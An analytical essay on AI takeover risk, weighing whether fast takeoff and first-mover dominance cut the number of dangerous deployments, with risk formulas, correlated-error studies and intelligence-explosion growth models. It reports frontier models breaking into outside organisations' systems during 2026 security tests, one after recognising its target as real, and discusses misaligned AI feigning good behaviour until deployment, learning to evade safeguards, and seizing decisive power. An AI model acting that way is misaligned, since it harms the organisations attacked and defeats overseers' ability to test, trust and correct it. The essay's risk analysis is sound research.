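# Fast takeoff, first-mover dominance and the number of AI deployers

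## The argument from many deployers and the question of who comes first

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, in ways its developers would reject. Concern about catastrophe centres on transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The worry is that a misaligned system of that kind might gain power over people and resist their attempts to take it back.

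How likely this is depends partly on how hard alignment is, how many developers deploy dangerous systems before anyone has solved it, and how closely those developers follow one another. If several reach dangerous capability within a few years, each adds another chance that something goes wrong. But if the first is far enough ahead, it (or its AI) may determine the outcome before anyone else can deploy a dangerous system.

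### Why anyone would deploy an unsafe system

A hard alignment problem leads to catastrophe only if somebody deploys a misaligned system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines deployment as moving a system out of development and testing and into a position of real-world influence. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and treats deployment as a separate question. He points out that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay up, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Similarly, if nobody could give a cleaning robot the right objectives, we would expect a weak market for cleaning robots. Companies also lose money when their products fail. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

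Carlsmith worries about systems that are useful and pass their tests but are still misaligned. A developer will shelve a system that visibly misbehaves, since nobody can use it. Tests cannot cover every situation a system will meet after release, particularly if the world is changing fast and nobody understands the system's inner workings. A capable enough system may also recognise what its testers want to see and behave well until deployment gives it more room to act.

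He compares the position to owning a laboratory of chimpanzees bred to be cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees would design vaccines, energy technology and military strategies in exchange for food, and they would take power for themselves if they saw a good opportunity. Most people would agree that they should stay in the laboratory. But in a pandemic, an election or a war, somebody would use them, and anyone who refused to would fall behind.

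A deployer also gets the profit or military advantage from its system while everyone shares the danger, much as with carbon emissions. Carlsmith notes that the comparison is imperfect, because people who release a world-ending system would be among its victims, which gives them a strong personal reason not to release it. But that reason is weaker if any one release adds only a little to the danger. A developer may correctly judge that its own system poses little risk and release it. Even so, he writes, "small risks can accumulate" over time and across many actors.

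### From one deployer to many

Once some developers can build such systems, more will follow unless someone actively prevents it, and they will not all be equally careful. Some will be overconfident about their own safety work, care more about profit or power than about harm to others, or operate where regulation and liability are weak. Carlsmith suggests an analogy with the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize's value tends to win the auction. If ten developers assess similar systems and nine decide to wait, the tenth is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Careless developers may even build the strongest systems, because they can spend more of their effort on capability. Their progress could then pressure careful developers to cut corners on safety.

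None of this makes a disastrous deployment certain. Pharmaceutical companies also gain by being first, but regulation and liability have mostly kept them from competing by cutting safety. The best-resourced developers may also be the more responsible ones. Governments and industries have held back from human cloning and, after accidents, from much nuclear power. Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to above 10 per cent a year later. Both estimates suggest that he expected much of the danger to meet effective resistance.

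Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects far worse, predicts that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well (item 4 of his list of reasons why advanced AI is lethal, in the edition on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website). He argues that chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors can get enough computing power to build a dangerous system. If all the strong actors hold back together, they only delay the point at which others can build one. To prevent it, they would have to completely halt progress in both hardware and software worldwide. A developer that builds only a weak, safe system doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody else will build the strong one.

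The general direction of this argument is better supported than its figures. Yudkowsky does not explain how he arrived at two years or five actors, and elsewhere in the same list the follower arrives after six months, a year or three years. The figures are best read as illustrations of a short delay.

Yudkowsky and Carlsmith also appeal to the number of developers for different reasons. Yudkowsky thinks the first misaligned system to operate at a dangerous level kills everyone, and that with current techniques the first system would almost certainly be misaligned, so one deployment is enough. The other developers matter to his argument mainly because their presence means that one developer can't prevent the catastrophe by declining to build the system. Carlsmith thinks a single deployment may well carry a low risk, but that the total risk becomes alarming over many deployments. Anything that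 stopped deployments after the first few would therefore weaken his argument much more than Yudkowsky's.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith thinks developers have more incentive to agree to wait than people assume. He works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the paper in his own name. Suppose a country believes the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if it rushes to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and gets there first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, it makes sense to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so holding back can be the better choice even for a selfish player. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which cooperation is stable as long as each side trusts the other to keep to it.

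A developer that thinks the risk is imaginary rushes whatever the others do, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one thinks this way. If a careful developer drops out of the race, everyone else's risk stays the same. If it uses its lead for safety work, it gets only as much time as it was ahead by. Carlsmith still supports trying for restraint, but he expects the number of potential developers to make a pause of several decades hard to sustain.

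### The window and the draws in it

The window is the dangerous period that begins when somebody can build dangerous AI and ends when developers can reliably align such AI or when something stops further deployments. A deployment draw is one developer's release or internal use of a dangerous AI system, treated as one chance of catastrophe. Internal use counts because a capable system might break out of a laboratory that never meant to release it.

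According to the argument from many deployers, the window stays open for years, developers deploy many systems in that time, and the chance of at least one disaster rises with each deployment. Treating each deployment as a separate chance of disaster is a simplification, since Carlsmith also allows for a catastrophe that builds up from the behaviour of many systems, none of which would have been enough alone.

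This argument assumes that the later draws happen, which depends heavily on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* distinguishes a fast takeoff from a discontinuous one (faster than past trends would have predicted), a concentrated one (one actor ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else) and an intelligence explosion (AI speeds up AI progress). Capabilities could rise very quickly along an existing trend, with several developers advancing together. Such a takeoff would be fast but not concentrated, and it might hardly change the number of draws.

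Takeoff speed affects concentration because a faster takeoff turns the same clock-time lead into a larger capability lead. A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and a capability lead is how much more the leader's systems can do at the same moment. In a slow takeoff, a developer three months ahead has a somewhat better product. In a takeoff that lasts three months, the same developer could have AI far beyond the human level while its rival is only reaching that level.

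A capability lead can grow into a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might be useless for it now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a dominant actor has to survive the other side's attacks. An outcome is unipolar if one actor can overrule all the others and multipolar if several have comparable power. An actor may be a company, a state or an AI system.

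### How a fast jump could end the sequence

The challenge to the argument from many deployers is that a fast jump in AI capability would make the first developer dominant, and its dominance would end the sequence of deployments after one or a few instead of many.

The argument holds whether or not the first system is aligned. An aligned system gives its developer the means to stop everyone else, a step Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal use". *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, argues that a power-seeking AI with substantial control over the future would prevent other AI systems from gaining similar power, since they might obstruct its plans. If it gains that power quickly relative to the delay before a second such system appears, one would expect a unipolar outcome. In both cases, rivals never deploy comparable systems, and humanity's future depends on the first system's goals.

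Fewer deployers need not mean less risk, however. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI of this kind has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is on humanity's side. If a large population of them survives, about a tenth are on humanity's side, and they think people would do better in a coalition with that tenth than depending on a single system. They hold this view tentatively, because war among the systems could kill people whom no system was targeting. It also depends on the aligned tenth being strong enough to protect anyone. In Carlsmith's chimpanzee example, the fact that no single human rules the world has not protected chimpanzees.

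If the first deployment is the only one that matters, it may also be riskier. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first AI and assumes that the first will be transformative. Each team then has a reason to skimp on safety in order to finish first. The belief that the winner takes everything could therefore increase the risk from that first deployment.

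That belief has prominent adherents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, states flatly that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was more conditional in the online reading group on Bostrom's book that Katja Grace (2014) ran, in *Superintelligence 7*. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception among technologies. On his account nearly everything rests on the jump, but a jump alone is not sufficient. For the sequence to end early, all of the following have to hold:

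- Capabilities rise from roughly human-level to far beyond it in days to months.
- The rise widens the gap between leader and follower. Rivals must be unable to steal the leader's systems, copy its methods or go through the same jump a few weeks later.
- The lead converts into control. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce this to a comparison of times: the first AI prevails if it can mount its attack in less time than the second AI's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The length of takeoff drops out of their simplest model, because they assume it is the same for both systems. Speed helps the leader only through its effect on the other quantities.
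- The leader, or its AI, actually uses that control to stop later deployments. The United States alone had nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not use them to prevent a Soviet bomb. Bostrom's reply, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports it, is that many of the things that hold humans back, such as an aversion to staking everything on an even bet, would not hold back an artificial system.
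- The leader stops making dangerous draws itself. Carlsmith points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that people who survive the first AI able to take over the world might go on to build a more powerful one, which they would also have to get right. A dominant developer that releases a new generation every year has removed its rivals' draws and kept its own.

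## How the number of deployments changes the risk

Suppose that every misaligned deployment is fatal and that each developer's success or failure is independent of the others'. Let p be the chance that one deployment is misaligned, and N the number of deployments before the window closes. A single deployment goes well with probability 1 − p, and all N go well with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

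If each deployed system independently has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 10 per cent after one deployment, 41 per cent after five and 88 per cent after twenty. Each of the twenty developers could still truthfully claim that its own system was 90 per cent likely to be safe.

| Chance that one deployment is misaligned | Risk after 1 | Risk after 5 | Risk after 20 | Percentage points saved by stopping after 1 instead of 5 |
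|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 4 |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | 31 |
| 33% | 33% | 86% | over 99% | 53 |
| 95% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% | 5 |

The last column shows how many percentage points of risk a first mover would remove by stopping everyone else. The reduction is small when p is 1 per cent, because the total risk from five deployments is still small. It is also small when p is 95 per cent, because the first deployment accounts for nearly all the risk. In that case, stopping after one deployment would raise the chance of survival from about 1 in 3 million to 1 in 20, a huge relative improvement, but humanity would still almost certainly be lost. The reduction is largest when p is about a third, far below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky assumes.

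Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose four of them each have a 5 per cent chance of deploying a misaligned system and a careless fifth has a 30 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent, and if all five deploy, the chance that at least one system is misaligned is 43 per cent. If the first to deploy stops the others, the risk falls to 5 per cent when that developer is a careful one, but only to 30 per cent when it is the careless one. A race to be first may also make a careful developer careless.

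The formula assumes that every misaligned deployment is fatal, which is a strong assumption. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's coalition argument depends on rejecting it, since they imagine people surviving even though most AI systems are misaligned. If a misaligned deployment has only probability d of defeating all attempts at containment, then p × d replaces p in the formula.

### The dates that determine N

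Developers reach the dangerous threshold one after another, and N counts those who deploy before reliable alignment or one actor's dominance closes the window.

Suppose five developers cross the threshold in months 0, 4, 10, 18 and 30, and each deploys immediately. A reliable alignment method becomes available in month 36, and p is still 10 per cent.

- If the first developer becomes dominant in month 3, nobody else has deployed, so N is 1 and the risk is 10 per cent.
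- If it becomes dominant in month 12, three developers have deployed and the risk is 27 per cent.
- If it becomes dominant in month 40, all five have deployed and the risk is 41 per cent. Reliable alignment arrived four months earlier, so dominance prevents nothing.

Earlier dominance lowers the risk only if it shuts out a developer that would otherwise have arrived. Dominance in month 19 leaves four draws and a risk of 34 per cent, the same as dominance in month 29. Moving the date from month 5 to month 3 cuts the risk from 19 per cent to 10 per cent, because it shuts out the developer that would have arrived in month 4. But if whatever sped up the leader also brings that developer's arrival forward to month 2, dominance in month 3 still leaves two draws.

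More than one developer can make a draw even when only one AI wins. Suppose, in the timing model of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, that the second AI gets loose ten days after the first, the first needs 20 days to prepare its attack, and the second needs 15 days to prepare its defence. The first attacks on day 20 and wins, because the defence would not have been ready until day 25. By then the second AI has been loose for ten days, so its developer has already made a draw.

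### Why failures would come together

The formula assumes that developers' risks are independent, but developers read the same papers, train on much of the same data and hire one another's staff. A developer that has watched a rival build a working system also has good reason to copy its method, since a failed training run is expensive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* acknowledges that safety can be correlated across developers even if they don't coordinate, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard for all of them.

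One way to model this is to give every developer the same p and treat its value as unknown. A beta distribution spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1, and two parameters set its shape. With parameters of 0.1 and 0.9, its mean is 10 per cent, but very little of the probability lies near 10 per cent. About 62 per cent falls on values of p below 1 per cent, and about 8 per cent on values above one half. Under this distribution, alignment is probably easy for all developers but might be very hard for all of them.

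The chance that five deployments all go well is now the average of (1 − p)^5 over this distribution, which is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.967 × 0.975 × 0.98, or about 0.79. The risk that at least one goes badly is therefore 21 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for independent draws. After twenty deployments, it is 31 per cent instead of 88 per cent.

The factors in that product explain the difference. The first deployment carries a 10 per cent risk. If it goes well, that is evidence that alignment is easy, so the chance that the next one is misaligned falls to 5 per cent. The risk keeps falling with each success, to 2 per cent for the fifth deployment. Most of the danger is therefore at the beginning, where a dominant first mover can do nothing about it, and stopping after one deployment reduces the total risk by 11 percentage points instead of 31.

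With full correlation, either every developer's system is misaligned or none is. The risk then stays at 10 per cent however many developers there are, so first-mover dominance does not reduce it.

The errors of today's language models are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between accuracy and agreement using a measure that corrects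 for chance.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, the chance that all of them would reject a given applicant is 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20 per cent got no interview anywhere. Correlation thus made unanimous rejection about 60 times as likely, which is bad for applicants. In alignment, however, correlation lowers the risk for a given p, because the unanimous result that matters is every deployment going well.

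It is still unclear how strong the correlation is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some of the models may have seen answers in their training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such results can change drastically depending on which models and questions researchers include and how they expect independent models to behave.

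These are also errors of knowledge and judgement, and two systems could share a blind spot about chemistry but still pursue different goals. Developers with nearly identical algorithms may use different data and methods in the later training that shapes a system's behaviour, so one might get that training right where another fails. The evidence is good enough to reject independence, but not to determine whether the beta distribution above has too much correlation or too little.

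Developers may also depend on the same supplier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI risks, calls this a single point of failure. It also lists events that could hit many companies at once, such as poisoned data that compromises every developer's training.

A small example came to light in the summer of 2026. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all broken into outside organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests with the same company, Irregular. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. Three rival developers had the same kind of accident because they relied on the same tester.

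### What counts as one draw

Those accidents are also hard to count. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access. These involved three models and three outside organisations. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces every developer's public disclosures about Irregular's tests to a single evaluation scenario and argues that they are "not materially separate incidents". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that Irregular gave no total and used words like "several" and "a handful".

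Irregular has an interest in a low count, but it is right that one mistake gave all these models their internet access. Counting one draw is therefore reasonable for the misconfiguration, but too low for the models' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and its written reasoning indicated that it had recognised the systems as real. Another Anthropic model published malicious software that ran on a security company's computer. OpenAI also lists an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, so Irregular's mistake doesn't explain every case.

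The same difficulty would arise with dangerous systems. A draw could be a developer, a model, a release or a single running copy, and p has to refer to the same unit as N. If the 10 per cent covers everything a developer does while the window is open, five developers make five draws, for a total risk of 41 per cent. If each developer releases four models and the same 10 per cent is applied to each model, N becomes 20 and the calculated risk rises to 88 per cent, although the actual risk hasn't changed. The chance per model would have to be 2.6 per cent to keep the total at 41 per cent.

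Copies of one model share the same trained parameters, so if one has a dangerous goal, the others probably do too. A developer may run millions of copies, and treating each as an independent draw would make disaster look certain for almost any p. But copies still encounter different situations. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Cases* of inputs too rare to come up in testing but common enough to come up in use. Running more copies makes it more likely that at least one will encounter such an input.

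Since internal use counts, a draw can begin before any public release. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count an AI as released once it is pursuing its goals autonomously, whether its designers intended that, let it happen by accident or failed to prevent its escape. If a developer uses its strongest model internally for six months before selling it, outsiders may not know the draw has happened, so they could easily underestimate N.

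Some AI catastrophes might not be caused by any one developer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies the ways in which people might deploy an AI that humanity could not survive. In most of its categories, one team is responsible and may fail to recognise the danger, lose control of the system or deploy it despite knowing the danger. Another category covers the case in which no single team was mainly responsible for building the AI. The number of developers still affects the risk in that case, but the total risk can't be calculated by treating each developer as a separate source of risk and adding them up.

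A count of deployments also leaves out how long each system stays in use. A system that runs for three years has more opportunities to cause a catastrophe than one that runs for three months. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) therefore adds up the hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. A cumulative hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). At 1 per cent a month, the cumulative hazard over a year is 0.12, so the probability is about 11 per cent. The repeated-risk formula gives nearly the same result if each month counts as one draw.

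Gan distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that the longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. A draw in the simple formula resembles step hazard. A developer that becomes dominant and runs the same system for decades adds no more step hazard, but its state hazard keeps accumulating.

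In his main model, Gan divides a fixed hazard among the developers, so three are as dangerous as one if all devote the same share of their computing power to capability research. In a variant, each developer brings its own hazard. Gan borrows illustrative figures from a scenario and does not offer them as estimates. They put the chance of catastrophe with three racing developers at 75 per cent. At the same pace, the variant would give 37 per cent for one developer and 90 per cent for five. Adding developers can make each of them slow down in the variant, but total risk still rises with each one added, from one to five. The two versions differ much as fully correlated risks differ from independent ones, and Gan doesn't claim to know which version is closer to the truth.

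### Learning between deployments

So far p has been the same for every developer, but later developers could learn from earlier ones and get better at alignment, which would lower p. Under the beta distribution, the chance of an unsafe deployment also falls after a safe one, but only because the safe one changes what people should believe about p. A run of safe deployments looks much the same in either case. But learning takes time, so how much developers learn depends on how far apart the deployments are.

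Gan's model includes safety research that lowers the hazard of every later system, at a rate he fits to his scenario. A year of this research cuts later hazard by about 64 per cent. Suppose all five developers in the timeline above benefit from it from month 0, and the first has a 10 per cent chance of deploying a misaligned system. The chance that at least one of the five deploys a misaligned system is then about 22 per cent, compared with 41 per cent without the research. If they arrive one month apart, in months 0 to 4, the chance is 36 per cent. A fast takeoff that brings all the developers to the threshold at about the same time would therefore lose most of the benefit of the research, unless one developer became dominant quickly enough to stop the others from deploying.

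Developers can also learn from attempts that fail. Clymer and colleagues call the repeated-risk formula "naive" when applied to the many systems one developer runs, because the developer would react if it caught one of them attempting something catastrophic. They consider a developer that withdraws all its systems after the first attempt it catches. If attempts continue until one succeeds or is caught, the chance that it succeeds is P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and an 18 per cent chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The risk then can't exceed 10 per cent, however many attempts there are. If the developer never reacted, 50 attempts would carry a risk of 64 per cent.

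That calculation also treats the attempts as independent. Clymer and colleagues point out that a system that fails without being caught may learn how the safeguards work and do better next time. The bound also applies to a single developer that controls all its own systems. Catching an attempt protects others only if the developer discloses it and its rivals act on the warning.

Some of this happened in the 2026 incidents. Anthropic started its review after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. But the review missed some of the test runs in which models had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records. The January break-in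 had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and a fast takeoff could take less time than that.

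## Whether AI that does AI research produces a sudden jump

AI has improved quickly in recent years, but a takeoff lasting days or months would need an additional mechanism. The one usually proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. A better model does this work faster or takes on harder parts of it, so the next model arrives sooner or is stronger. The developer then uses that model to help develop its successor.

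AI that does AI research would not necessarily produce a sudden jump. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't follow, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. A developer could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow down, if ideas became harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them.

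The loop in which AI improves AI could run fastest through software, meaning algorithms and training data. A developer can use a better algorithm on the chips it already owns, whereas new chips require factories and power. Researchers at Forethought call a runaway loop of this kind a software intelligence explosion.

### When the loop speeds up

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed to train an equally capable model. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

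A standard growth model, which the economist Charles Jones developed for research in general, relates A to research effort E:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only about 52 per cent, perhaps because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A slows progress by about 24 per cent for the same effort.

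With human researchers alone, E has to keep growing to keep progress steady. But if AI does the research, better algorithms also increase E. The simplest assumption is that E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling of A takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. The sum of all the doubling times is finite, 6 / (1 − 0.87) or about 46 months, and A would be infinite by then. No real software can become infinitely efficient, so the loop would hit some limit before that point.

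Swapping the two values makes r about 0.67. Each doubling then takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

| Doublings of A | Total improvement | Months if r = 1.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 23 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 35 | 60 | 121 |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 43 | 120 | 605 |

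The three cases look similar at first. After a year, A has grown 4.5-fold in the accelerating case, 4-fold in the steady case and 3.7-fold in the slowing one. Measurement errors could easily hide differences of that size. In the accelerating case, the growth rate takes 23 months to double, so a developer that waited for a clear doubling before taking the loop seriously would have used up half the time it had left in the model.

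### How much progress might fit into a year

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that r could well exceed 1. They base this on evidence about how much past research effort improved AI algorithms, and conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns without more chips.

The estimate is fragile because r depends on two growth rates that outsiders can't measure well. If progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which gives an r of 1, on the boundary. But the estimates they cite for headcount growth at leading developers range from doubling to tripling each year. If effort only doubled each year, the same progress would imply an r of about 1.6.

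How sudden the jump is also depends on how fast the loop runs at the start. If A triples each year, a doubling takes about 7.6 months, and with an r of 1.5 the model takes almost five years to reach its limit. If full automation immediately made research five times as fast, the first doubling would take a month and a half, and the whole process would finish within a year. So even with an r only slightly above 1, the loop could produce a lot of progress in a short time if automation sped up research enough at the start and software had enough room to improve.

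Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to estimate the overall effect. They guess that such an explosion has about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years. A year of progress here means a year of recent gains from software and computing power combined, although in their scenario software has to produce all of it. They pay particular attention to the initial speed-up from automation and to how far software is from its limits.

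Training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model) has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Algorithms add a threefold yearly gain, so effective compute grows roughly 13-fold a year. That comes to roughly 2,500-fold over three years and more than 100 billion-fold over ten. Achieving these gains through software would take about 11 doublings of A for the three-year jump and about 37 for the ten-year jump, so it makes sense that Davidson and Houlden consider the larger jump much less likely.

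Even the smaller jump would matter for the argument from many deployers, because a follower a year behind the leader would be behind by several years' worth of software progress. But three years of progress in 11 months would still be slower than the takeoff in days or weeks that some scenarios assume.

### Computing power and experiments

The main objection is that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. An AI that proposed a hundred times as many ideas would still have only the same chips to test them on.

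How much this slows the loop depends on whether thinking can substitute for experiments. Suppose each contributes half of research effort, and a developer gets a hundred times as much thinking from AI without adding any chips. If the two substitute for each other moderately well, total effort might rise tenfold (the square root of 100), because better planning makes each experiment more useful. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, effort doesn't rise at all once all the chips are busy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, used past price changes to test which case is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

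Eth and Davidson raise a second problem, which is that training a new system from scratch takes months. If each turn of the loop required a three-month training run, there could be at most four turns a year, however quickly AI did the rest of the work.

They reply that algorithmic progress relieves both constraints. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more experiments, and a training run that takes three months now could take less time later. In the growth model, A therefore increases the effective supply of experiments as well as the supply of researchers.

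This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the improvements working at a fixed level of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the developer gets more chips.

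They also suggest how an AI might keep improving itself without more chips. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected computing power to keep growing. An AI limited to a fixed number of chips would look for different algorithms and might find ones that make better use of small runs. Nobody has tried this on a large scale, so we can't tell from past data how well it would work.

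Data could be another constraint. Beren Millidge (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress has come from better data. Filtering out bad training text is probably a one-time gain, but AI may be able to keep producing new practice tasks for later models.

Better AI earns more revenue, which can relieve some of these shortages by paying for more chips. A developer can benefit from this long before AI affects the whole economy, but it still has to wait for the chips to be made and connected to power. Local opposition can also block data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect feedback loops that include chip technology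 and the wider economy to start more gradually, though they could eventually become very fast.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

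- The return to research, which is r in the growth model. They put it at about 1.
- The increase in research effort from a more capable AI.
- The increase in AI capability from better algorithms.

The second and third replace the simple assumption that effort grows in proportion to A. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Past data suggest that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. If r is 1, the loop therefore sustains itself when each additional point increases research effort by about 15 per cent (1 divided by 6.5).

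They compare this with the record since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Early evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all, but Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

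Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Their value for r is also uncertain. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while others they cite put the gain at 3.5 times or even 10 times when they include all stages of training. With these estimates, and research effort still tripling each year, the same formula gives quite different answers.

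| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Extra effort needed per index point | Strength of loop if AI made researchers 4 times as productive | Strength of loop if it made them twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The loop sustains itself only if its strength is above 1, which happens only in the case with the highest estimates of both progress and productivity. Even that case overstates the loop's strength, because it treats a gain in engineers' productivity as an equal gain in total research effort. If researchers account for a third of the cost of research and computing power stays fixed, making them four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold. The strength then falls to about 0.4, even if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

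So the evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each additional point to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This indicates that the company finds AI researchers increasingly useful, but also that research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, r is lower than 1.

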